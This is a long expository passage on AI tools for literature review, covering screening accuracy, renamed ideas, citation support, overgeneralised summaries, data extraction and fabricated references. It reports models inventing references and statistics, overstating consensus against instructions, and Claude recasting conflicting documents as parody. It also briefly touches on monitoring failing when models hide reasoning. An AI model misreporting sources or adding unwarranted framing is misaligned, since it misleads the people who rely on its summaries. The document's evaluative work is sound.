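High recall is also of little use unless the filter rejects irrelevant papers. A filter that keeps a random 80% of papers has 80% recall and rejects 20% of the irrelevant ones. For any random filter, those two percentages add up to 100. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening* tested 515 prompts on four medical reviews, using open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Average recall was 83.6%, but the models rejected only 36.6% of the irrelevant papers. Those figures add up to 120, which is not far above chance. The prompts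 with the best balance had 72.2% recall, rejected 66.1% of the irrelevant papers, and would have cut the screening work by a little over a third.

Training a model on the review itself can do much better. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human screeners' decisions. Across the review's 8,277 studies, it kept 91.18% of the relevant ones and rejected 86.38% of the rest, slightly better than the filter in the worked example. But humans had already rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts for that review, so the model could save them little work. The method would be more worthwhile for a review that someone intends to keep up to date for years.

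In the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models reached 67.5% and 80% recall on a hand-labelled sample. The reviewers judged this too low to let the models exclude papers on their own, so people decided disagreements and uncertain cases. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that single models' stated confidence matched their actual accuracy poorly, even when overall accuracy was high. This is a reason to check a random sample of the discarded papers instead of only those the model was unsure about.

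### From medical trials to forum posts

None of these trials screened forum posts, so their percentages carry over much less well than the procedure they suggest. That procedure is to favour recall, read what the model keeps and sample what it drops.

Medical abstracts usually state who the patients were, what treatment they got and what the researchers measured, so a model can easily check criteria such as "randomised trial in adults". A forum post may open with an anecdote and not give its result until much later, or the important finding may be in a comment. A model that screens posts should therefore read the full text. This is affordable now, but it makes the task less like the one in the screening trials, where models nearly always saw only titles and abstracts.

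Medicine also has a more settled vocabulary. Databases such as PubMed tag papers with subject headings from a controlled list, so a search for a heading also finds papers that use other words. AI has no good list of this kind. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) could match only about a quarter of the concepts from current AI papers to a merged computer science vocabulary of 13,551 terms, and only 5.9% of the datasets and tools. AI safety concepts that first appeared on a forum are presumably no easier to match.

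Even the inclusion rule is harder to write, because two careful people may disagree about whether a paper on data poisoning counts as AI safety. If they do, the model has no correct verdict to reproduce. The models did worse in software engineering than in medicine, and software engineering is probably the better guide because many of its terms are also loose. Huotala and colleagues mention different readings of key terms as one source of the models' mistakes.

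Precision also depends on the proportion of candidates that are relevant. If the filter from the worked example recognised relevant and irrelevant papers as well as before, but only 80 of the 3,000 candidates were relevant, it would keep 72 of those along with about 637 irrelevant ones. Precision would fall from 60% to 10%. The low precision in many medical trials partly reflects how rare relevant papers are. The same model could have much higher precision when applied to a broad question and a collection of safety posts.

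### One idea under two names

The same idea often has several names in research. Participants from several fields complained about this in *Beyond Text* (2025), a study of how experts work with documents. One gave the political example of rural communities, which talk about microgrids as a way to stop depending on big utilities rather than as climate action. Political renaming also happens in AI safety. For example, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

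Language models can sometimes see through a change of name. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case from mathematics. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and four colleagues had proved a theorem about what they called an "α-ratio cover". This is a subset A of a region K such that for every point θ in K, some point φ in A satisfies

θⱼ ≤ α φⱼ for every coordinate j

They came to the problem from statistics. They gave GPT-5 the theorem, which was not yet public, and asked for similar known results. After eight minutes it answered that their cover was essentially the "approximate Pareto set" of multicriteria optimisation, with 1 + ε in place of α, and pointed them to the 2000 paper that introduced the modern framework. A keyword search would not have found this connection.

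According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), one project used AI to go through 700 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open, with human experts checking the results. It dealt with 13 of them, eight of which already had published solutions that the database's maintainers had missed. Nobody knows how many of the other 687 also have published solutions, so this shows that models can find such work but not what share of it they find.

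Both examples involve mathematical definitions, which stay the same when their names change and so give a search something exact to match. AI safety mostly lacks such definitions. "Deceptive alignment" and "scheming", for example, overlap heavily, but writers have used each term in more than one sense, so a person might reasonably be unsure whether two posts describe the same idea.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports the most direct test. Researchers disguised published work as 380 new research proposals and asked AI judges to reject any that weren't new. Each judge compared a proposal with about 20 papers, either with the source paper included or with it removed. A judge that rejected a proposal for good reasons should accept it once the source was removed. The strictest rule, which rejected a proposal if any one of its central claims seemed to appear in earlier work, caught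 all 380 copies. But it still rejected 197 of them after the source was removed, along with 56.8% of 400 ideas that researchers later published. A method called ClaimNov, which examined the claims separately but gave one verdict on the whole proposal, reduced those false alarms to 1.5% and still caught disguised copies.

So a model can recognise an old idea in new words when the original is in front of it. The test leaves out the hard part of search, getting the original into the pool of 20. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its system looks for papers that match an informal idea, including papers that use different terminology. It got a correct paper into its top five for 53.3% of queries, compared with 43.3% for ChatGPT's research agent and 36.7% for Gemini's. There were only 30 queries, so its lead over ChatGPT is three queries, and ChatGPT did better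 on the hardest ten. Yang and colleagues leave forum search for later work.

People also miss old ideas in new wording unless they are told to look for them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts were asked to search specifically for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. They judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly on ideas that a model had deliberately reworded. A researcher about to start a project should ask "who has done this before?", which probably leads to a different search than "what is new here?"

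The reverse problem, when many ideas share one name, wastes time but hides fewer relevant papers. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) found 148 papers with a method or system called PRISM, spread over 92 of 200 topic clusters. One of them is about model safety. Biologists also use "alignment" to mean matching up DNA sequences. An embedding search or a model can usually separate these meanings using the context.

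To find other names for an idea, it helps to describe its mechanism in plain words, without the current term, and ask a model what people in other fields or earlier years might have called it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends repeating the search with any new terms that turn up. It also recommends following citations, because a paper may cite the work it extends even when the two share little vocabulary. Forum comments can also supply another name, as when someone asks "isn't this just X?" under a post.

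Nobody seems to have published a test of any of this on renamed AI safety concepts. A test would be fairly easy to build. A few people who know the field's history could collect fifty pairs of posts that make the same argument in old and new vocabulary, and count how often a tool finds the older post when given the newer one.

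## Summaries and answers that match their sources

A tool can find exactly the right paper and still misreport it. A sentence that cites a source has to pass four tests:

1. Existence: the source exists.
2. Relevance: the source is on the subject of the sentence.
3. Support: the source backs up the claim.
4. Scope: the claim keeps the source's qualifications, such as which models the researchers tested and how certain they were.

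Fabricated references are a separate problem, which a reader can detect by checking whether the source exists. The other three failures involve real sources, so a reader who only checks that the link works won't notice them.

Suppose a research agent writes, "Claude misreports about one in three of the documents it summarises", and cites *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a paper on how alignment training can make models report sources unfaithfully. The paper exists and is on the subject. The number also comes from the paper, where Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only 66.7% of one group of documents.

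The agent's sentence is too broad. The 66.7% applies to official-sounding documents whose claims conflicted with what the model had learned. When the claims agreed with what it had learned, faithfulness was 32.3 percentage points higher, or about 99%. Both figures come from a prompt that asked for the answer directly. When the prompt made the model reason step by step first, only 10.3% of its responses to conflicting documents and 42.4% of its responses to agreeing documents were faithful. As a general figure, 66.7% is therefore much too low for some uses and much too high for others. An accurate sentence would specify Claude Sonnet, the direct prompt and the conflicting claims.

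A source can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and links to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so a checker that only compares topics would wrongly approve the citation.

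### How often citations support their sentences

Research agents usually cite relevant pages, but those pages often don't support what the agents write. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write cited reports on 130 research questions from two benchmarks. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of sentences supported by the cited pages ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

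The true rates may be somewhat higher. The software assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures.

Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's support rate from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%, while relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues describe the average fall as "approximately 42%", but it is 42 percentage points, and the average relative fall is about 53%. Two papers on citation accuracy, one by Leung and colleagues and the other *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* by Spitale and Germani (2026), repeat the 42% without correcting the unit.

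Many of the errors seem to come from combining many documents at once. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each component's output with its input in three open-source research agents. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled outputs, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. In the three agents' final reports, citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed them.

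An unsupported sentence may still be true. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the best of the three agents, only about 31% of the errors in final reports were claims that went beyond the input given to the component that made them. Most of the others were citation problems, such as a true sentence that had lost its reference. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, about 95% of the errors were unfounded claims, and it repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Readers can fix a missing citation by finding the source, but they have to delete an invented statistic.

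Other tests give much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. In *ReportBench* (2025), cited statements matched their sources 78.87% of the time for OpenAI's agent but 31.43% for o3, the model behind it, so accuracy depends on the rest of the system as well as the model. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found unfaithful citations in 1.0% of graded answers from the lightest version of GPT-5.6 and 1.8% of those from GLM-5.3-Flash.

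The last of these tests supplied a fixed set of retrieved documents, and most of its prompts asked for an answer in a specified format. This task is much easier than writing a long report from the open web. Someone who gives a current model one post and asks one question about it can expect far fewer bad citations than someone who asks for a survey of the field.

### Summaries that claim too much

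A summary can get every number right and still make a finding sound more general than it is. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the quantity or group that a finding applied to, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. One study found that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, but DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

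Peters and Chin-Yee asked language models to summarise 100 medical abstracts. Given a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts, Llama 3.3 of 71, DeepSeek of 29, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 14. Most models did worse when told not to introduce inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 61 and DeepSeek's to 67, though Claude's fell to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

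These rates measure how often the wording became broader, not how often a reader would be misled. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted, though that is often harmless. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make their tools summarise results in the past tense, but none of the three prompts they tested specified the past tense.

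One possible cause is that models read general statements too broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, in *Generics in science communication*, found signs of this in two leading models. The part of the paper a tool reads may also matter. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study tested one model on papers from one publisher, but it is a reason to prefer tools that read the full text.

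Newer tools still overstate what a body of literature shows. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools from mid-2026 the full text of 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Of these papers, 84 mention it only in passing, but Claude Code labelled 40% of the 84 as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. When asked where the literature agreed, all three gave answers that were more confident than the papers justified. One claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had told it not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. A tool that makes the same mistakes with AI safety papers could count a paper as evidence about scheming just because its introduction mentions scheming.

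How much a summary can leave out depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Spitale and Germani express this with a formula for the value of a summary of length L:

V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L)

Here R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, C is the attention that reading takes, and U is whether the reader can act on the text at all. Shortening a summary lowers C, so at first the summary's value rises. Below some length, the summary has no room for the conditions that make the finding valid, and U falls sharply. Someone deciding whether to open a paper can use a much shorter summary than someone designing an experiment around its result.

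Spitale and Germani raise the best objection to their own argument, which is that the alternative to reading a summary is often reading nothing. This seems right when someone is deciding what to read, and a slightly overstated summary may do no harm then. It becomes dangerous if they save it and paste it into a grant proposal a year later. Spitale and Germani present this danger as a prediction, because nobody has tracked machine-written summaries from first use to last.

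### Extracting data into tables

Some tools fill in a table instead of writing prose, with a row for each paper and columns for details such as sample size. Elicit has reported accuracy 13–26% higher than that of trained research staff, according to *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), which set out to test the tool independently. Two other papers also compare Elicit with human extraction: *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (Meliante, Coco and colleagues, 2025).

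| Test of Elicit | When the team ran it | Table entries | Complete and correct | Incomplete or missing | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meliante and colleagues | February 2023 | 1,274 | 51.4% | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | July 2024 | 90 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | August–September 2024 | 140 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 4.3% |

In both 2024 tests, about 4% of Elicit's entries were wrong and a larger share were incomplete. That larger share differed between the tests, probably because the teams asked for different things and judged completeness by different standards. In both, Elicit handled study design well in every paper but struggled with information about outcomes. Bianchi and colleagues found its account of the treatment's effects incomplete in 19 of 20 trials. Helms Andersen and colleagues asked for one variable specific to each review's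 main outcome, and Elicit got it completely right in 22 of 30 papers. Three of its four wrong entries included values that appeared nowhere in the paper.

Elicit has since changed its models and improved how it reads tables, so its current error rates are probably lower. The pattern is still a useful warning for anyone tabulating AI safety experiments. A column for which model the researchers tested should be easy to fill, but the column for the effect under each condition, which usually matters most, needs closer checking.

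### The AISafety.info chatbot

AISafety.info, a volunteer project also known as Stampy, answers common questions about AI safety and has built a chatbot based on the field's texts. *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a post by one of the volunteers, describes how engineers who had worked on Stampy's search set out to make Kirchner and colleagues' Alignment Research Dataset searchable.

The chatbot uses an updated and more selective version of that dataset. It includes AISafety.info's own articles, arXiv papers, entries from the wiki Arbital, and relevant posts with enough votes from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Software regularly fetches new articles and splits them into passages of fixed size. The chatbot answers by retrieval-augmented generation, and its prompt includes instructions for citing the passages. It first used GPT-3.5, and the developers later planned to switch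 to Claude 3.

Users can choose from three levels of difficulty. The chatbot also shows short definitions of jargon and suggests follow-up questions that people have already answered. These human answers have a different background colour.

The developers warned that the chatbot was a very early prototype and might give inaccurate or inappropriate answers despite its references. Every passage keeps a link to its source, so citations should lead to real documents, usually on the right subject. But those documents may not support the answer, or may support only a narrower claim. Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a result from its conditions, and the simplest answers have the least room for qualifications.

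The developers asked users to report hallucinations and planned more formal evaluation. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the chatbot's sources support its answers. A reader later asked whether other tools had superseded it. They probably have for most questions, because a current research agent can read many of the same public texts with a far better model.

### Speculation, old models and refuted posts

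Many AI safety texts argue about systems that nobody has built yet, and much of their meaning depends on hedges. Suppose a post argues that monitoring might fail if future models learn to reason without writing out their steps and developers still rely on reading the models' reasoning. The summary "Monitoring will fail" drops both conditions and the "might", turning the argument into a prediction the author never made. The overgeneralisation rates for medical abstracts are weak evidence of how often this happens, because those abstracts reported results rather than chains of conditional argument.

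Models may also change arguments that run against their training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Claude often presented a document as parody or a thought experiment. With the step-by-step prompt, it did so in 57.5% of its responses to conflicting documents on safety-related themes, while no other model exceeded 7.5%. A newcomer who asks for a summary of a post attacking a popular safety method could therefore get disclaimers that aren't in the post. Asking the tool to quote the post's main claim before commenting on it would make such changes easier to spot.

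Experimental results also go out of date quickly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites announcements of Gemini 3.5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, all made between 19 May and 16 July 2026. If a result is summarised as "language models do X", readers can't tell which of these generations, if any, the researchers tested. People omit these details too. Spitale and Germani cite the overgeneralisation rates of 26–73% without naming the three models or saying that the tests took place in early 2025. A good summary of an experiment gives the exact model and the date in the same sentence as the result.

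The hardest case is a post refuted in its comments, because an accurate summary of the post can pass all four tests and still mislead. A tool misses the refutation if it indexes only the post, and it may attribute a critic's words to the author if it treats the post and comments as one text. NotebookLM made a similar mistake in the Spanish plume test, where it quoted a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript as if it came from the article. One of the three reviews also repeated an error from several of the papers by describing the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is of warm, dry air above a moist layer.

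A tool for forum posts should therefore store each comment separately, with its writer's name, and look for corrections or replies in which the post's author concedes the point. It can't automatically accept the comments over the post, since they may be wrong too. A test could use posts whose authors have publicly retracted a claim and count how many summaries mention the retraction, but nobody seems to have run one.

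### Quotations, second models and spot checks

Asking a tool to quote the passage behind each claim lets software check whether the quoted words appear in the source. In the Spanish plume test, every quotation that Codex and Claude Code put in their tables was exact, while NotebookLM altered 7 of 101. But an exact quotation may support only part of the claim.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to quote a passage for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. Most of Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections Opus 5 had read for better passages, its share of fully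 supported claims rose to 85.1%. So the guidelines usually supported what Opus 5 wrote, but it had quoted too little of them. An equivalent mistake in the invented monitoring experiment would be to quote "54 of 60" without the condition that the stronger model had no information about the monitor.

Passages from the sources can also help the model that writes the answer. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's writing component passages instead of the notes it usually received, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the component not to use information without a citation worked about equally well. Each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

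A second model can check whether a citation supports its claim, but it also makes mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. The models' F1 scores for judging support, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The differences were within the margin of error, so paying for an expensive checker brought no clear benefit. An F1 score of 0.75 could mean that precision and recall are both 75%. In that case, the checker would approve 86 of the about 115 citations that supported their claims, along with 29 that did not.

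Checkers do better on narrower questions. In a cardiology study by Shin and colleagues, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a model that verified references step by step caught 60 of 62 faulty ones. Most of the faults were identifiers that led to a different article, which is easier to check than whether an article supports a sentence. A panel of models can also mark doubtful statements for a person to check, as *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* did with cancer research.

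Comparing the output of two tools is a promising way to catch errors in data extraction. Helms Andersen and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same papers as Elicit. At least one of the two made an error in 20 of the 90 entries, but they made the same error in only one entry. Checking every disagreement would therefore have exposed nearly all the errors, though some disagreements would have been harmless. Two people normally extract the data independently. Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest letting AI do the second person's extraction, so that this person can resolve differences between the AI and the first extractor.

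People still catch mistakes that citation checks miss. The experts in the Spanish plume test noticed a claim that a current of warm air brought cooler air, and an abbreviation that was given the wrong meaning. They were less reliable at judging overall quality. One gave Claude Code's review an average of 4.32 out of 5, and the other gave it 2.82. Asking an expert whether particular sentences are right is therefore more useful than asking for a score.

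Some teams check every entry that an AI tool extracts. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, one of three reviewers checked each entry extracted by Elicit. A reader with less time can check a random sample. If 27 of the 80 cited sentences in a report are unsupported, checking seven at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only four are unsupported, the reader must check 42 for the same chance. A short spot check can therefore reveal a report with many unsupported sentences, but it can easily miss a few, so any sentence that a decision depends on needs its own check against the full source.

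## References that do not exist

A language model can cite a paper that nobody wrote, because it produces references the way it produces any other text, by predicting likely next words. For a paper on monitoring AI systems, it might predict a title containing "oversight", three surnames common in machine learning, a recent year and a well-known conference. It will probably reproduce a real reference that appeared often enough in its training text. Otherwise, it still produces something in the right format. Training on human feedback can make this problem worse, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), because it penalises the answer "I don't know".

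Models are likely to invent more references on subjects with a small literature. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% and 29% on the less-studied binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Newer models probably do better, but many AI safety topics have only a handful of papers. GPT-4o also gave DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for 33 of its invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so a working link is weak evidence that a reference is real.

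*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examined 108,000 references from nine models and found that author names were wrong far more often than any other part. This makes sense, since a model can partly guess a title from the subject but not who wrote the paper. Some invented names recur. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

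Fabrication also depends on whether the prompt asks for citations. The ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request any, so all the fabrication came from prompts that did. Asking a chatbot to add ten references to a finished paragraph is therefore risky. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models agreed on a reference, but models presumably agree more often on famous papers, which a reader could have found anyway.

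### Why retrieval does not end the problem

A tool with retrieval can copy references from real documents instead of composing them. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references and found that academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind almost never invent references. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. The remaining errors are mostly small mistakes in the index and citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

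General research agents have a worse record. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested web addresses from ten models and agents of 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model or agent, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages had probably never existed, though the archive misses some pages, so a few may have been real. The rate was 10.7% for two research agents together and 4.8% for models that searched only once. Agents may do worse because they combine the addresses of several pages they have retrieved into a new one. A high rate isn't inevitable for agents, since OpenAI's had a rate of only 3.5%, compared with 13.3% for Google's.

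Three newer models reduced their dead links to under 1% by using a link checker before answering. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, also used the checker but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

### Invented works, altered works and clerical errors

A reference that fails a check may still point to a real work. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) distinguishes several cases that an automatic check can easily confuse.

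| Kind of reference | Example | What a check finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented work | "Explanations as Programs", supposedly in a machine learning journal | No trace of the work |
| Chimeric reference, which mixes details of real works with false ones | The Self-Refine paper with its correct arXiv identifier, but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title | The identifier leads to a real paper with a different title and authors |
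| Real work with a wrong identifier | A correct title with another paper's DOI | The title exists, but the link leads elsewhere |
| Real work with a damaged entry | Formatting code left in the reference | A partial match or none |

İlter counts the first two as fabrications, because the publication they describe doesn't exist. The other two are usually ordinary mistakes, and readers can still find the work.

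Confusing these cases can ruin a study, and it ruined the first version of İlter's. That version, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language model research could not be traced. In November İlter withdrew the figure and reported 0.14% instead, or 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. The original software read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the text after them, and it treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it flagged as phantoms was a fabrication. It also extracted nothing from 16 papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. A high fabrication rate is therefore suspect unless somebody has checked a sample by hand.

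### An audit of 111 million references

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoids judging individual references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar.

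Some real works always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unmatched rate had risen since before ChatGPT. In simplified form, their estimate is

invented references ≈ N × (u − u₀)

where N is the number of references, u the share without a match, and u₀ the share without a match before language models came into wide use.

| Source, August 2025 | Estimated share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
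| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, these four sources gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because they checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. They also accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so an invented title could pass once enough people had copied it. But the estimate subtracts a baseline, which removes only errors that stay constant. If authors also began to cite more works that the databases lack, the estimate is too high.

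Social science and computer science (which includes most machine learning) had the highest rates of invented references. Within arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing tended to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). Papers by small teams and inexperienced authors also had more. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted references from a model without checking them all.

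Many of the names in these references match no known researcher. The researchers who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. They were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points. Real references in the affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors, so a reading list from a model may favour well-known researchers even when every item on it exists.

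Moderators and journals caught few of these references. About 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

### Fake references per paper in medicine

A second audit, published by Columbia University researchers in *The Lancet* in May 2026, looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. One paper had 18 fake references out of 30. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

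These rates count fake references per 10,000 papers, not per 10,000 references. They don't measure how many papers are affected, because one paper can contain several fakes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 had at least one fake reference in early 2026, or about 36 per 10,000. Review articles had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, and other papers had 10.6. Longer reference lists in reviews may explain part of that gap.

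The two audits' rates differ roughly twentyfold when both are counted per reference. The Columbia team checked about 39 references per paper, so its late-2025 rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references for PubMed Central. The main reason for the gap is probably that the Columbia team checked only references with an identifier. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried a wrong one. According to Practical Neurology, the team also measured how many of its detections were correct but not how many fabrications it missed, so its figure is better read as a minimum. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024, though neither proves that a language model wrote any particular reference.

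### The chance that a review contains one

Even a low rate per reference adds up over a long list. If each reference has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a review with 100 references contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, the chance is 32%, and at İlter's 0.14% it is 13%.

Fabricated references tend to cluster, because an author who pastes in one unchecked reference has probably pasted in others. If İlter's 13 fabrications had been spread at random, around ten of the 50 surveys would have contained at least one. Only four did, and two of those had 11 between them. The 63% is therefore somewhat too high for a single review, but anyone who finds one invented reference should check the whole list. As with unsupported sentences, a short spot check can easily miss a single invented reference.

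### Two cases in writing about AI

A 2025 review of AI safety research contained invented titles, and similar errors have appeared in government and business writing about AI. South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. At least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The responsible minister said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

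The consulting firm KPMG withdrew an October 2025 report on AI agents after several organisations disputed its claims about their use of AI. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* lists the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London among them. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, had examined the report's 45 citations. The accounting news site Going Concern reports that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 gave a real source a paraphrased title or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. Most of KPMG's bad citations were garbled versions of real sources, whereas South Africa's draft cited works that didn't exist. GPTZero's chief executive warns in The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* that people and AI systems reuse such reports because they trust large consulting firms.

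### Automatic reference checkers

Software can check a whole reference list in minutes. It splits each entry into title, authors, year and identifier, looks for the closest record in databases such as Crossref, and compares the details. Some tools give a graded result. *Hallucination Detector* (Romero and Choudhary, 2026) describes a tool that scores the agreement on title, authors and venue.

False alarms are the main weakness of citation checkers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. A manual check of every reference had already found problems with 33, including wrong DOIs and invented works.

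| Checker | Problems caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of these references had problems, which is far more than in a typical paper. At the same error rate, in a review with one invented reference and 99 good ones, RefChecker would flag about 50 of the good ones. Three documents are too few to show how well the tools work in general. Better input also helps a lot. İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of PDFs and needed to review only 326 of 9,281, or about 3.5 per 100.

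Chimeric references are the hardest to catch. Romero and Choudhary's tool missed a few fabrications that closely resembled a single real paper. In İlter's audit, comparing author names flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, because the altered titles often did not lead to the real work. Looking up the identifier would have wrongly confirmed another two. İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

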